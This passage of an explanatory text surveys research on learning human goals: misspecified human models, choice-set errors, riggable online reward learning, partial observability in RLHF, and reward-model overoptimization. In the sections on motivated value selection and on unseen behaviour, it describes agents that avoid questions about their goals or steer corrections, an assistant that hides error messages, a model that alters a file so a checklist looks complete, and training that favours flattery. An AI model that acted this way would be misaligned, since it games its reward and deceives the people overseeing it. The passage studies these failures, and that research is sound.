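Oxford computer scientists Skalse and Abate worked out in 2022 exactly how wrong the three standard human models can be before the learned goal suffers. They assume that the learner has unlimited data on the behaviour produced by a person's true reward function, and that it picks a reward function that would produce the same behaviour if its human model were right. The weaker of their two standards for the result requires the learned and true reward functions to have the same best policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy is unavailable.

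| Assumed human model | The learner still finds the best policies if | The learner still ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | The model is exactly right, and the person sometimes uses every equally good option | Never |
| Boltzmann | The person tries every action sometimes and the best action most often | The model is right, except perhaps about how often people err |
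| Maximum entropy (people seek reward but also act as randomly as they can) | There is no simple rule | The model is right, except perhaps about how much randomness people like |

The condition in the Boltzmann row allows almost any pattern of mistakes, provided that the best action is the most common one in every situation. Ordinary biases break this condition when they make a mistake habitual. The owner who rushes off to football skips the sweeping every Sunday, so on Sundays the mistake is the most common action and the learner concludes that the owner wants crumbs. Alice put off her paper on eight days out of nine, so her mistake was also the most common action.

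Misjudging how often people err is harmless because it only multiplies the whole reward function by a constant. A learner that overestimates the owner's reliability will infer the right goals but underestimate how strongly the owner cares about them. Villin and colleagues derive the same result for their method. The result holds only if the learner can choose a weaker version of the goal. The robot that expected one lapse in a hundred could choose only between two goals of fixed strength, so it switched to the wrong one. The strength of a goal also matters when a robot has to weigh it against something else or decide whether asking permission is worth the trouble.

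### A discount factor that is slightly off

The learner also has to assume how much the person discounts later rewards and how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that any mistake about either one removes the guarantee, even by the weaker standard. They wrote that a small mistake would presumably lead to a reward function with similar best policies, but left the question for later work.

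Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, re-examined this presumption and found that it doesn't hold in general. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank every policy alike, to 1, where the rankings are exactly reversed. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one, the distance between the learned and true reward functions can reach 0.5, which they call very large. Geometrically, that distance is an angle of 60 degrees between the two.

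The kitchen example of potential shaping helps explain how a tiny error can do this. The 9 extra points for entering the kitchen and the 10 lost by leaving on the next step cancel out only if the discount factor is exactly 0.9. If the real factor is 0.89, each visit gains 9 − 0.89 × 10 = 0.1 points. That is trivial, but a learner that assumes 0.9 could fit the behaviour equally well with extras a hundred times larger. With 900 points for entering and −1,000 for leaving, a robot that later planned with the correct factor would gain 10 points from every unnecessary visit to the kitchen, which could easily outweigh what the owner wants.

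A mistake about outcomes works the same way. Suppose a reward function gives 804 points for a dry floor and −796 for a wet one. Mopping is worth 4 points on average if it leaves the floor dry half the time, but 20 points if it does so 51% of the time.

Skalse and Abate point out that researchers' estimates of people's discount factors vary widely, so nobody knows these values to two decimal places.

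They also prove that no human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the goal, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, guarantees a good result if the observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts. For example, a Boltzmann owner who prefers a clean floor by 0.01 points uses the bin 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers a dirty floor by 0.01 points uses it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed rate can therefore reverse the inferred goal.

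The robot does little harm if it mixes up these two owners, because both are nearly indifferent. The distance measure leaves out how strongly people feel, because a machine with only one goal pursues it in the same way whether the goal is strong or weak. But this means a mix-up between two people who hardly care counts as much as one between two people who care a great deal.

### A bound on the damage

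Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked almost the same question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and reached a much more hopeful answer. They start, however, with a worst case about as bad as anything in Skalse and Abate. A person sets a dial between 0 and 1. The learner sees one choice, a setting of 1, and concludes that the person likes high settings. In fact the person likes low ones, but has a compulsion that makes settings extremely close to 1 a billion times likelier than they would otherwise be. The affected range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely differs from what the learner's model predicts, yet the learner gets the goal as wrong as it can.

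Hong and colleagues prove that such a case exists whenever actions vary continuously, whatever the data and however small the error in the human model. They consider it contrived, since the person's bias has to fall on precisely the actions that the learner happened to see. Under two further assumptions, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

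θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function, and θ̃ for the ones the learner infers. The left side is the average squared error in θ̃. On the right, D_KL measures how badly the assumed human model π̃ predicts the person's real behaviour π*, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving this prediction error halves the limit on the average squared error.

One assumption is that exactly one reward function best fits the person's behaviour. The other, strong log-concavity, roughly means that an action that loses appeal as a reward parameter rises can't regain it later. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. The constant *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception, a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the parameter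 is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

The right side of the formula measures how badly a robot would predict a person if it knew that person's true goal. The robot with swapped numbers predicted its owner perfectly, but only by assuming the wrong goal. If it had known that the owner wanted C, it would have predicted very badly, so the bound allows a large error. A designer who doesn't know the person's goal can't calculate the right side, and so can't tell how large an error the bound allows.

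The limit can also be extremely loose. Hong and colleagues work out how large the prediction error could be if the person misjudges the chances of different outcomes. In their grid test, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the formula multiplies the person's misjudgement by 75,000. If a person thinks the chance of slipping is 29% when it is 30%, the formula allows a prediction error of up to 1,500. For comparison, a model that gives a one-in-a-million chance to what the person does scores about 14. The real error would be far smaller, but the formula can't be used to show that, so the case for optimism depends mostly on the experiments.

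| Test | What the learner had to find | How the person departed from the assumed model |
|---|---|---|
| Three 8×4 grids with lava, where 30% of moves go astray | How much the goal is worth, from 1 to 4 | Underestimated the chance of going astray, or undervalued later rewards |
| Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game, with simulated pilots | Where the landing pad is | Misjudged the engines' power, or hadn't finished learning to fly |
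| Lunar Lander with data from ten real people | Where the landing pad is | Mishandled gravity, and often crashed before getting far enough sideways |

In the simulated tests, the error in the learned reward grew less than proportionally as the person's behaviour moved away from the model. For the last test, the researchers trained a network to imitate the ten people's combined flights and treated it as the true human. They gave the learner a series of human models, from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation network itself. The closer the model came to the people, the smaller the error in the learned location, and there was no sign of a small error in the model causing a very large one in the result. The Minecraft assistants that Laidlaw and colleagues built three years later also did best with human models that predicted real players well.

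### Why the two conclusions differ

The theorems are consistent, since both groups find that the worst case is terrible. They draw different conclusions mainly because they let the learner consider different sets of goals. In each of Hong and colleagues' tests, the learner had to find a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it could not choose a reward function that adds 900 points for entering a kitchen and takes away 1,000 for leaving. Skalse and Abate let the learner choose any reward function, and their results on discounting and outcomes depend on strange ones like this.

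Skalse and Abate accept that a shorter list of possible goals might avoid these results. Their 2022 paper gives an extreme example in which the goal always rewards one particular event. A wrong discount factor then does no harm, because it no longer affects which policies are best. If the true goal is only probably on the short list, this guarantee holds with the same probability.

But shortening the list caused the trouble for the owner who wanted quiet while the baby slept. A longer list is more likely to include the right goal, but it also includes more goals that a learner with a slightly wrong model of people could mistake for it. Neither group of researchers measures this trade-off for any realistic list.

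Hong and colleagues measure error by directly comparing the parameters of the two reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that this measure places a very weak goal close to its exact opposite, but a goal far from the same goal multiplied by a thousand. They add that in most real cases more than one reward function fits the data, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

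Hong and colleagues' optimism seems justified for a narrow task whose goal can be described by a few numbers, but their tests provide little evidence about a machine that has to learn what people want in general. Skalse and Abate show that the usual methods come without a guarantee, but not that they usually fail.

Later work has added more guarantees, each with its own conditions. Villin and colleagues allow for a person who is slightly mistaken about the task's objective. If some nearby reward function explains the person's behaviour, the learned reward works about as well in a new environment as the person's own behaviour would. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers a learner that sees only part of the situation, has an inexact model of how the world works, and learns from people's comparisons. The bias from its mistaken beliefs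 shrinks with the square root of its error about the world, so halving the bias requires cutting that error to a quarter.

### Options the person never had

A learner can be right about how people choose but wrong about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The vacuum cleaner that treated a jammed bin lid as a free choice made the same kind of mistake.

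Freedman and colleagues tested this in four simulated 20×20 grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and a robot inferred how much the person minded lava and delay. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The researchers randomly chose one set of routes for the person and a different set for the robot's model of the person, then measured how many fewer points the robot scored than a robot that knew the person's real options.

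| What the robot got wrong | Could the person choose the best route? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left out some routes the person had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added some routes the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added some routes, including the best one | No | 0.23 |
| Left out some routes and added others, including the best one | No | 2.06 |

A negative loss means the mistake happened to help. The median loss was zero in every row because most mistakes didn't change the robot's choice of route. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average loss is exactly zero if the person would choose the same route from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely with the person's and the robot's swapped. Each loss is then matched by an equal gain in the swapped case.

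The last row includes a single loss of 24.7 points, the worst in the experiment. In one example of this kind, the person has only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the worse route and wrongly believes that several shorter routes with less lava were available. To the robot, the person seems to have picked the worst option, so it concludes that they like lava and long journeys, when in fact they dislike both.

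A more realistic mistake also did noticeable harm, losing the robot 0.67 points in another grid. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as most people probably would. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people have many options, since this makes the last row of the table less likely. They also think that a robot should fall back on a safe behaviour if a person does something it believed impossible. The advice is sensible, but it rests on randomly chosen sets of routes, and they acknowledge that real people's options don't vary in this way. The first suggestion also wouldn't have helped the shopper's robot, which went wrong by assuming too many options.

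### Biases that help the learner

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrational behaviour can help a learner infer a person's goals. They simulated people with eight departures from perfect rationality, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. Each simulated person acted in 20 small random worlds, and a learner had to work out which of 64 possible goals the person had.

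A learner that treated a biased person as rational apart from random noise did much worse than one that knew the bias, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior. But a learner that knew the type of bias and only roughly its strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This supports Hong and colleagues' view that imperfect improvements to the human model are worth making.

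If the learner modelled the bias correctly, seven of the eight departures from rationality could make a person's preferences easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. Loss aversion was the exception. Chan and colleagues give the example of drivers. In a certain traffic situation, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed, so watching them reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so a learner that knows the driver is short-sighted can tell whether they like speed.

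The type of bias matters because a machine that assumes the wrong one can misinterpret what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A machine that instead attributes the missed deadline to an excessive preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

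### Learning people's errors from data

Since nobody can list all of people's biases, Shah and colleagues tried to have the machine learn them. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, predicting what the person would do from a goal and a situation. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the goal until the predictions matched the person's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof rules this out without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tried two versions with different assumptions. In one, the machine first saw some tasks where it knew the person's goal. In the other, it assumed that people are close to optimal and started the network off accordingly. Both versions also assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption because people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks.

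Learning people's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation. This loss of accuracy "dwarfed" the gain from learning the biases, even when the machine had tasks with known goals to learn from. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would need to combine learning with what they already know about human biases.

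Later work on the same test superseded this conclusion. Instead of imitating planning, Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network to infer reward directly from behaviour. Using 5,000 examples, their method came close to the best possible score with all six kinds of simulated person and with noisier versions of each. It matched or beat the 2019 method in every case.

They also tried it on a simulated robot arm, using demonstrations that would mislead most methods. The score is 1 if the arm or object reaches the goal and 0 if it ends no closer than it began. In one test, the demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked it up. The robot scored 0.82 with the learned reward and 0.90 with the true one, while standard imitation methods scored zero or less. The method also worked much better when demonstrators made consistent errors than when they made random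 ones, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that a known bias can be informative.

The learner has to see a lot of labelled cases, though. In the tests below, the demonstrator circled around the wrong spot.

| Training tasks | Labelled situations per task | Score for reaching a point | Score for picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
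| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| True rewards | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The top row represents 12.8 million labelled situations. A simulator could supply these labels because a program already defined the reward. Schwarzer and colleagues think people could collect enough labels by hand for simple tasks, and they leave goals without a known reward to future work. They also report that when the labels missed places the robot later explored, the learned reward sometimes had false peaks, and the robot settled on those instead of the real goal.

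The method also requires new users to behave like the people in the training data. If they don't, the swapped numbers can return. A vacuum cleaner trained on households that use the bin would misinterpret an owner who wants a clean floor but tips the crumbs into the garden for the birds. The designer therefore has to choose people whose mistakes are typical, even though the method removes the need to describe those mistakes.

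### Testing the two views on real people

Testing any of this on people is difficult because researchers don't know what those people really want. Chan and colleagues used simulated people for this reason. They explain that experimenters who asked people for their goals would have to interpret the answers using some assumption about human error, and a wrong assumption would mislead them about the results too.

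For small tasks, researchers can get round this by assigning goals. They could pay volunteers by the point in a game with known rewards and record how they play. They would then have a learner infer the rewards using several human models of increasing accuracy, choosing from longer and longer lists of possible rewards. They would test the learned rewards in a version of the game with different odds and a different time limit. If Hong and colleagues are right, the losses will shrink steadily as the human model improves, however long the list is. If Skalse and Abate's worst cases are common in practice, a slightly wrong model will cause large losses once the list is long enough. Researchers could also use the recordings to test how well Schwarzer and colleagues' method works on volunteers from a group it hasn't seen.

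On the theoretical side, someone would need to describe a set of goals broad enough to include what people want but without the strange reward functions behind Skalse and Abate's results, and then prove a useful bound for that set. Skalse and Abate also leave open whether their result on discounting applies to people who discount hyperbolically, as Alice did.

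## Can the learning setup itself go wrong?

A machine could have the right goal among those it considers and an accurate model of human error, and still learn the wrong goal because of how its learning setup was designed. The designer decides whether the machine acts while it is still learning and how much of its behaviour people see, and either choice can let the machine benefit from bad evidence.

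### A reason to avoid the question

Armstrong (2015) pointed out in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that a machine learning its goal gains if the answer turns out one way rather than another, which is usually not true of a machine learning a fact. The machine already uses a provisional goal to choose its next action, including which questions to ask and whom to ask. He called the result motivated value selection. A machine that learns by asking could wait until people are tired, word its questions ambiguously, or pick an example that gets an answer its provisional goal favours and then generalise from it. For instance, people react differently to pulling a lever that sends a train towards one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, though the two cases are formally quite similar.

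His example comes from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks baking cakes and causing deaths are equally likely to be its correct goal. It has time to bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 point under the matching goal and nothing under the other. It can also ask its programmer which goal is correct, and it will accept the answer.

If the agent doesn't ask, causing three deaths is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks without knowing what the answer will be, it gets 1 point after "cake" and 3 after "death", an average of 2, so it asks. Now suppose it has worked out from earlier evidence that the programmer will say "cake", but its rule for updating on evidence changes the probabilities only when it hears the answer. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and causes three deaths, although it knows the programmer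 would have said "cake". If cakes had been the easy option, it would instead have tried to get someone to say "cake", and would have given up as many as 1.5 points to do so.

A cruder mistake makes the agent avoid the question even when it can't guess the answer. If it rates its future actions by its present 50-50 mix of values, asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, again less than 1.5. Armstrong thinks designers could easily make this mistake without noticing, because it takes only a very small change to the formula.

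To remove the incentive, he requires that no action can change the agent's average expectation about which goal is correct. If P(C(u)) is the probability that goal *u* is the correct one, then for every goal and every action *a*

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big] = P(C(u))$$

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". Ordinary Bayesian beliefs about facts already meet this condition, because the average of the possible updated probabilities always equals the present one. An agent that doesn't know the answer meets it when it asks, since the probability of "cake" will move to 0 or 1 with equal chances. But an agent that knows it will hear "cake" breaks the condition, because asking is certain to raise the probability from 0.5 to 1. If its rule met the condition, the probability would have been 1 as soon as it could predict the answer, and it would have baked the cake without asking.

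The robot vacuum cleaner that jammed its owner's bin lid fails the same test, because jamming the lid was certain to lower the probability that its goal was a clean floor.

Armstrong also requires the equation to hold given any further fact, because an agent can satisfy the condition above and still avoid learning about its goal. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which goal is easier, but will find out before it acts. It expects 1.5 points. A reliable source then offers to tell it that the correct goal is the harder one. After hearing this it would expect only 1 point, so it avoids the conversation. The probability of each goal stays at 0.5 throughout because the agent doesn't know which one is harder, so the condition is still satisfied.

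He didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the full condition, and wondered if the condition was too strict to be useful. The condition also leaves the agent with no special interest in learning its goal. Designers might want to add such an interest, at least at the start, but then the agent could have a reason to avoid a person who is likely to contradict its earlier teachers.

His fallback was to compensate the agent for changing its mind. Suppose it expects 100 points from its present goal and would expect 40 from a new one. When it switches, the designer adds a constant 60 to its score, so it expects 100 either way and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Carey found that exactly indifferent robots have no reason to keep the correction mechanism working, and this agent has the same weakness. It would also sacrifice anything its next goal might value for a tiny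 gain under its present one. The compensation works for any signal the designer names, so the designer still has to say which attempts to change the goal are legitimate.

### Learning a goal while acting on it

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the average reward function it learns. In an *unriggable* process, that average is the same whatever the agent does, much as in the 2015 condition. An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter condition, in which the reward function is determined by facts about the world that the agent can discover but can't change.

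They tested the difference with a program that plays a child asking a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The program moves on a grid of twelve squares, with the father one square away and the mother two. Collecting money earns 10 points if "banker" is right, collecting a stethoscope earns 1 if "doctor" is right, and each step loses 0.1. The program adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches and stays undecided if it asks neither. A second program treats as correct whatever the mother would say if it went straight to her, and the researchers scored both programs by that standard.

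| What the program expects | What the ordinary program does | Points it credits itself with | Points by the mother's answer | Points for the comparison program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Walks to the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | Asks the father because he is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
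| The parents agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the program makes a trip to hear an answer it could already predict, and loses 0.4 points by any standard. The next row repeats Armstrong's cake example, where the program can credit itself with half of the banker's reward as long as it doesn't ask.

The coin-toss case is unriggable, since each parent is equally likely to give either answer, but the program still goes wrong. Armstrong and colleagues give a starker example with chess. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch that reverses which colour earns the point without changing the side it plays. Whatever it does, there is a 50% chance that the point will be for a white win and a 50% chance that it will be for a black win.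 To earn the most points, the program should still flip the switch, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

They do offer a general repair, which resembles Bostrom's sealed envelope. A machine told to maximise the reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't tamper with that reward, but one told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the note itself. It could instead be told to maximise the reward somebody *would have* written if nobody had turned the machine on. Writing its own note would then give it no evidence about what the person would have written. Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable this way.

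The drawback of this repair is that somebody must choose the hypothetical situation. The comparison program did well partly because the researchers made the mother's answer correct by definition. Somebody must also define the terms. A machine told to rely on "asking a parent", for example, needs to know what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, "it will almost certainly be riggable". This is a problem for the 2015 research priorities, which wanted systems that learn values at run time. It doesn't rule such systems out, because people can supply new evidence at run time as long as nobody changes the rule for interpreting it. In theory, an assistance game works this way, since the robot's actions affect only how much it learns about the person's goal. But a fixed rule has to be right from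 the start because it can't be repaired later, and the robot with swapped probabilities became surer of the wrong goal every day. Leaving the rule open to correction gives the machine a reason to steer the corrections. Armstrong and colleagues hope for compromises that are almost unriggable and still easy to modify, but they don't have one.

### When people can't see what the machine did

The child in the grid manipulates its own learning by choosing whom to ask. A machine can also gain from bad evidence without interfering with anyone if the people judging it see only part of what it does.

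*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell and Dragan co-wrote, analyses this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its example, an assistant installs software while a person reads the log. The assistant can add a short instruction that hides error messages. If an installation fails with its errors hidden, the person sees the same log as if the assistant had never tried it.

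As an invented example, suppose a working installation is worth 10 to the person, no attempt is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to fix. Installations work half the time. Installing with errors visible is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. But the person thinks a silent log means a hidden failure only one time in five and no attempt otherwise, so they value a silent log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. To them, hiding errors looks worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 4.4, so training on their feedback favours hiding errors. It would stop doing so if they thought a silent log meant a hidden failure more than one time in three.

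Lang and colleagues describe *deceptive inflation*, in which a system raises its apparent value by making people overestimate it more. Their definition of deception doesn't depend on what the system intends. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which a system gives up real value to stop people from underestimating it. They compare it to a student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser proving how hard they worked, when taking only fifteen minutes would have left time to discuss what to do next.

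They prove that if standard RLHF settles on a policy that isn't the best one, and the best one would have scored lower, then the chosen policy must have at least one of these faults. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view. The chosen policy looks better than the best policy but is really worse, so its apparent value minus its real value must be higher than the best policy's. That can only happen if people overestimate the chosen policy more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best policy.

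The problem would disappear if the person knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly, because they could then work out what a silent log is worth on average. But a person who already knew how the assistant behaves would have little need to watch it. In other cases, the learner could correct for the person's limited view if it knew what the person believes on seeing each log. Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four small tests with simulated evaluators.

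| Task | What the person thinks a silent log means | What standard RLHF learned | What learning that allowed for the person's view produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, works half the time | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Install and hide errors | Install and hide errors |
| CUDA, works one time in ten | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Install openly, though it will probably fail | Don't install (the best choice) |
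| NumPy, works half the time | 90% chance of a quiet success | Don't install | Install with a normal log (the best choice) |
| NumPy, works half the time | 10% chance of a quiet success | Install with a long log the person dislikes | Install with a normal log (the best choice) |

Accounting for what the person could see helped in three of the four tests. It failed in the top row because a successful CUDA installation looks the same to the person whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors. The learner can infer only the average value of these two kinds of success from the feedback. If the average is 10, both could be worth 10, or one could be worth 0 and the other 20. A learner that picks the wrong values may hide errors even with a perfect model of the person. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck.

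They also prove a more reassuring result than Skalse and Abate's on discounting. If no ambiguity of this kind remains, a sufficiently small error about the person's beliefs causes only a small error in what the machine learns. But their own first example does not meet that condition.

These are toy problems with simulated evaluators, but there is also evidence from people and from working systems. In an early experiment, people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists this case and later ones. In one, a language model altered a file without the simulated evaluator knowing, so that a checklist looked complete. In another, language models could mislead people with limited time or skill into overrating the models'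 answers and programs.

Lang and Forré suggest treating feedback as a judgment of what the person *thought* happened. If an evaluator praises the robot hand because they believe it grasped the ball, the machine should learn that grasping is good, not that hovering in front of the ball is good. Their 2025 version drops the unrealistic assumption that people hold a probability for every possible sequence of events. It assumes instead that people judge a few features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and add up how much they like each one.

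The method needs people's beliefs to vary enough. Suppose an evaluator cares about grasping and about gentle movement, and every clip that seems to show a grasp also seems gentle. A rating of 10 could then mean 10 points for grasping and none for gentleness, or 2 for grasping and 8 for gentleness. If the robot can also grasp roughly, the ratings don't show how much the evaluator values a rough grasp. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the clips cover, in a precise mathematical sense, every combination of features that can actually occur.

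Nobody can list the features a real person uses. The paper instead proposes using a richer set of features, from which the person's own can be recovered as weighted sums, and suggests taking this set from inside a large AI model. The work is theoretical, and the paper calls the proposal preliminary. If it works, the designer would no longer have to assume that evaluators see everything, but would have to trust an AI model's representation of what evaluators think they saw.

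### The version that companies adopted

RLHF became the usual way to train language models to do what people want. The 2018 paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, set out the plan behind RLHF and listed the 2015 research priorities among the work it built on. In that plan, a reward model learns what to achieve, and another system trains against it to learn how.

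The plan assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, as most people manage to do with each other. It also assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it, which Shah counted in favour of narrow learning too. This second assumption is weakest where a result is easy to judge but the judgement is wrong, as Lang and colleagues' log reader shows.

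For a language model, the usual steps are:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers repeat this many times.
2. They train the reward model so that the gap between its scores for two answers predicts the choice, usually by assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational.
3. They train the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as.

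Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, write the last step as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here *r* is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and D_KL measures how much the trained model π's answers differ from those of the original model π_ref. The weight β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

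Suppose the original model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the flattering one 3 points higher. The trained model gives the flattering answer 69% of the time with β at 1, and 98% of the time with β at 0.5. Researchers have found reward models that overrate flattery and others that overrate length.

### Pushing too hard against a learned score

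Gao and colleagues measured the effect of this pressure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too slow and expensive, so they used a stronger "gold" reward model instead. They trained weaker reward models as substitutes for it, optimised answers against the substitutes, and tracked both scores. The substitute's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

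For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve. If *d* is the square root of the divergence D_KL from the original model,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the size of the reward model and how much data it learned from. With invented values of 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*, the curve gives these figures.

| Divergence from the original model | True gain |
|---|---|
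| 1 | 2.0 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 25 | 2.0 |
| 55 | 0 |
| 100 | −3.0 |

Whatever the formula's constants, the gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence that gave the best result. Beyond that, the formula predicts that the system will be worse than it was before training.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty on drifting brought no measurable benefit. For a given amount of drift, it raised the substitute's score but left the gold score unchanged, so it acts mainly like stopping training earlier. A larger language model didn't help much either. It started out better and gained less from training, but the gap between its substitute and gold scores was about as large.

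The problem remains in some newer methods that drop the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for people's. The formula above fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the balance between divergence and quality, but the decline remained and may have got worse. Developers still have to decide when to stop training, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) was still examining how the stopping point should depend on the number of comparisons.

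All these experiments share the weakness of treating another model's opinion as the "true" quality. They show what happens when a system optimises an imperfect copy of a judge, but they can't show what happens when the judge is also wrong, so they probably understate the problem.

### Scores that come with doubt

The usual reward model gives one number per answer, so an answer unlike anything in its training data can get the same score as one that thousands of comparisons support. An obvious improvement is to have the model also estimate how uncertain each score is. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty in language models by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), treats this as one of the main ways to stop systems from exploiting errors in their rewards.

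Developers can train several reward models on the same data and compare their scores. Earlier researchers had tried taking the average, taking the lowest score, and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami and colleagues show that all of these are special cases, or approximations, of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a suspicious answer 3 points and the other two give it −1, while all ten give an ordinary answer 1 point. The suspicious answer wins on average, 2.2 to 1. With β at 1, the formula gives the suspicious answer 0.54 and the ordinary answer 1, so the ordinary answer wins. With a very large β, the formula's result approaches the average, and with a very small β, it approaches the lowest score, which is −1 for the suspicious answer.

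The formula comes from imagining an opponent who may shift the probabilities towards bad outcomes but is penalized for each shift. Under a Bayesian treatment, the signs reverse and doubt makes an answer *more* attractive. In the example, the suspicious answer would get 2.78. So uncertainty doesn't produce caution by itself. In the off-switch game, the caution came from the machine's option to wait for a person who knew better. A language model has no such option during training, so the designer has to add the caution by hand.

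The paper contains no experiments, and its advice depends on reward models with accurate uncertainty estimates, which are hard to get. People's comparisons usually reach the reward model as plain wins and losses, so a preference that 51% of people share can look the same as one that 99% share. With five reward models, the estimated spread in their scores is typically off by about 71%. Models that share data and design can also share mistakes. If the log readers in Lang and colleagues' example preferred hidden errors, ten reward models trained on their choices would all score hiding errors highly, and no measure of disagreement would reveal the problem.

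### How much of the 2015 proposal is left

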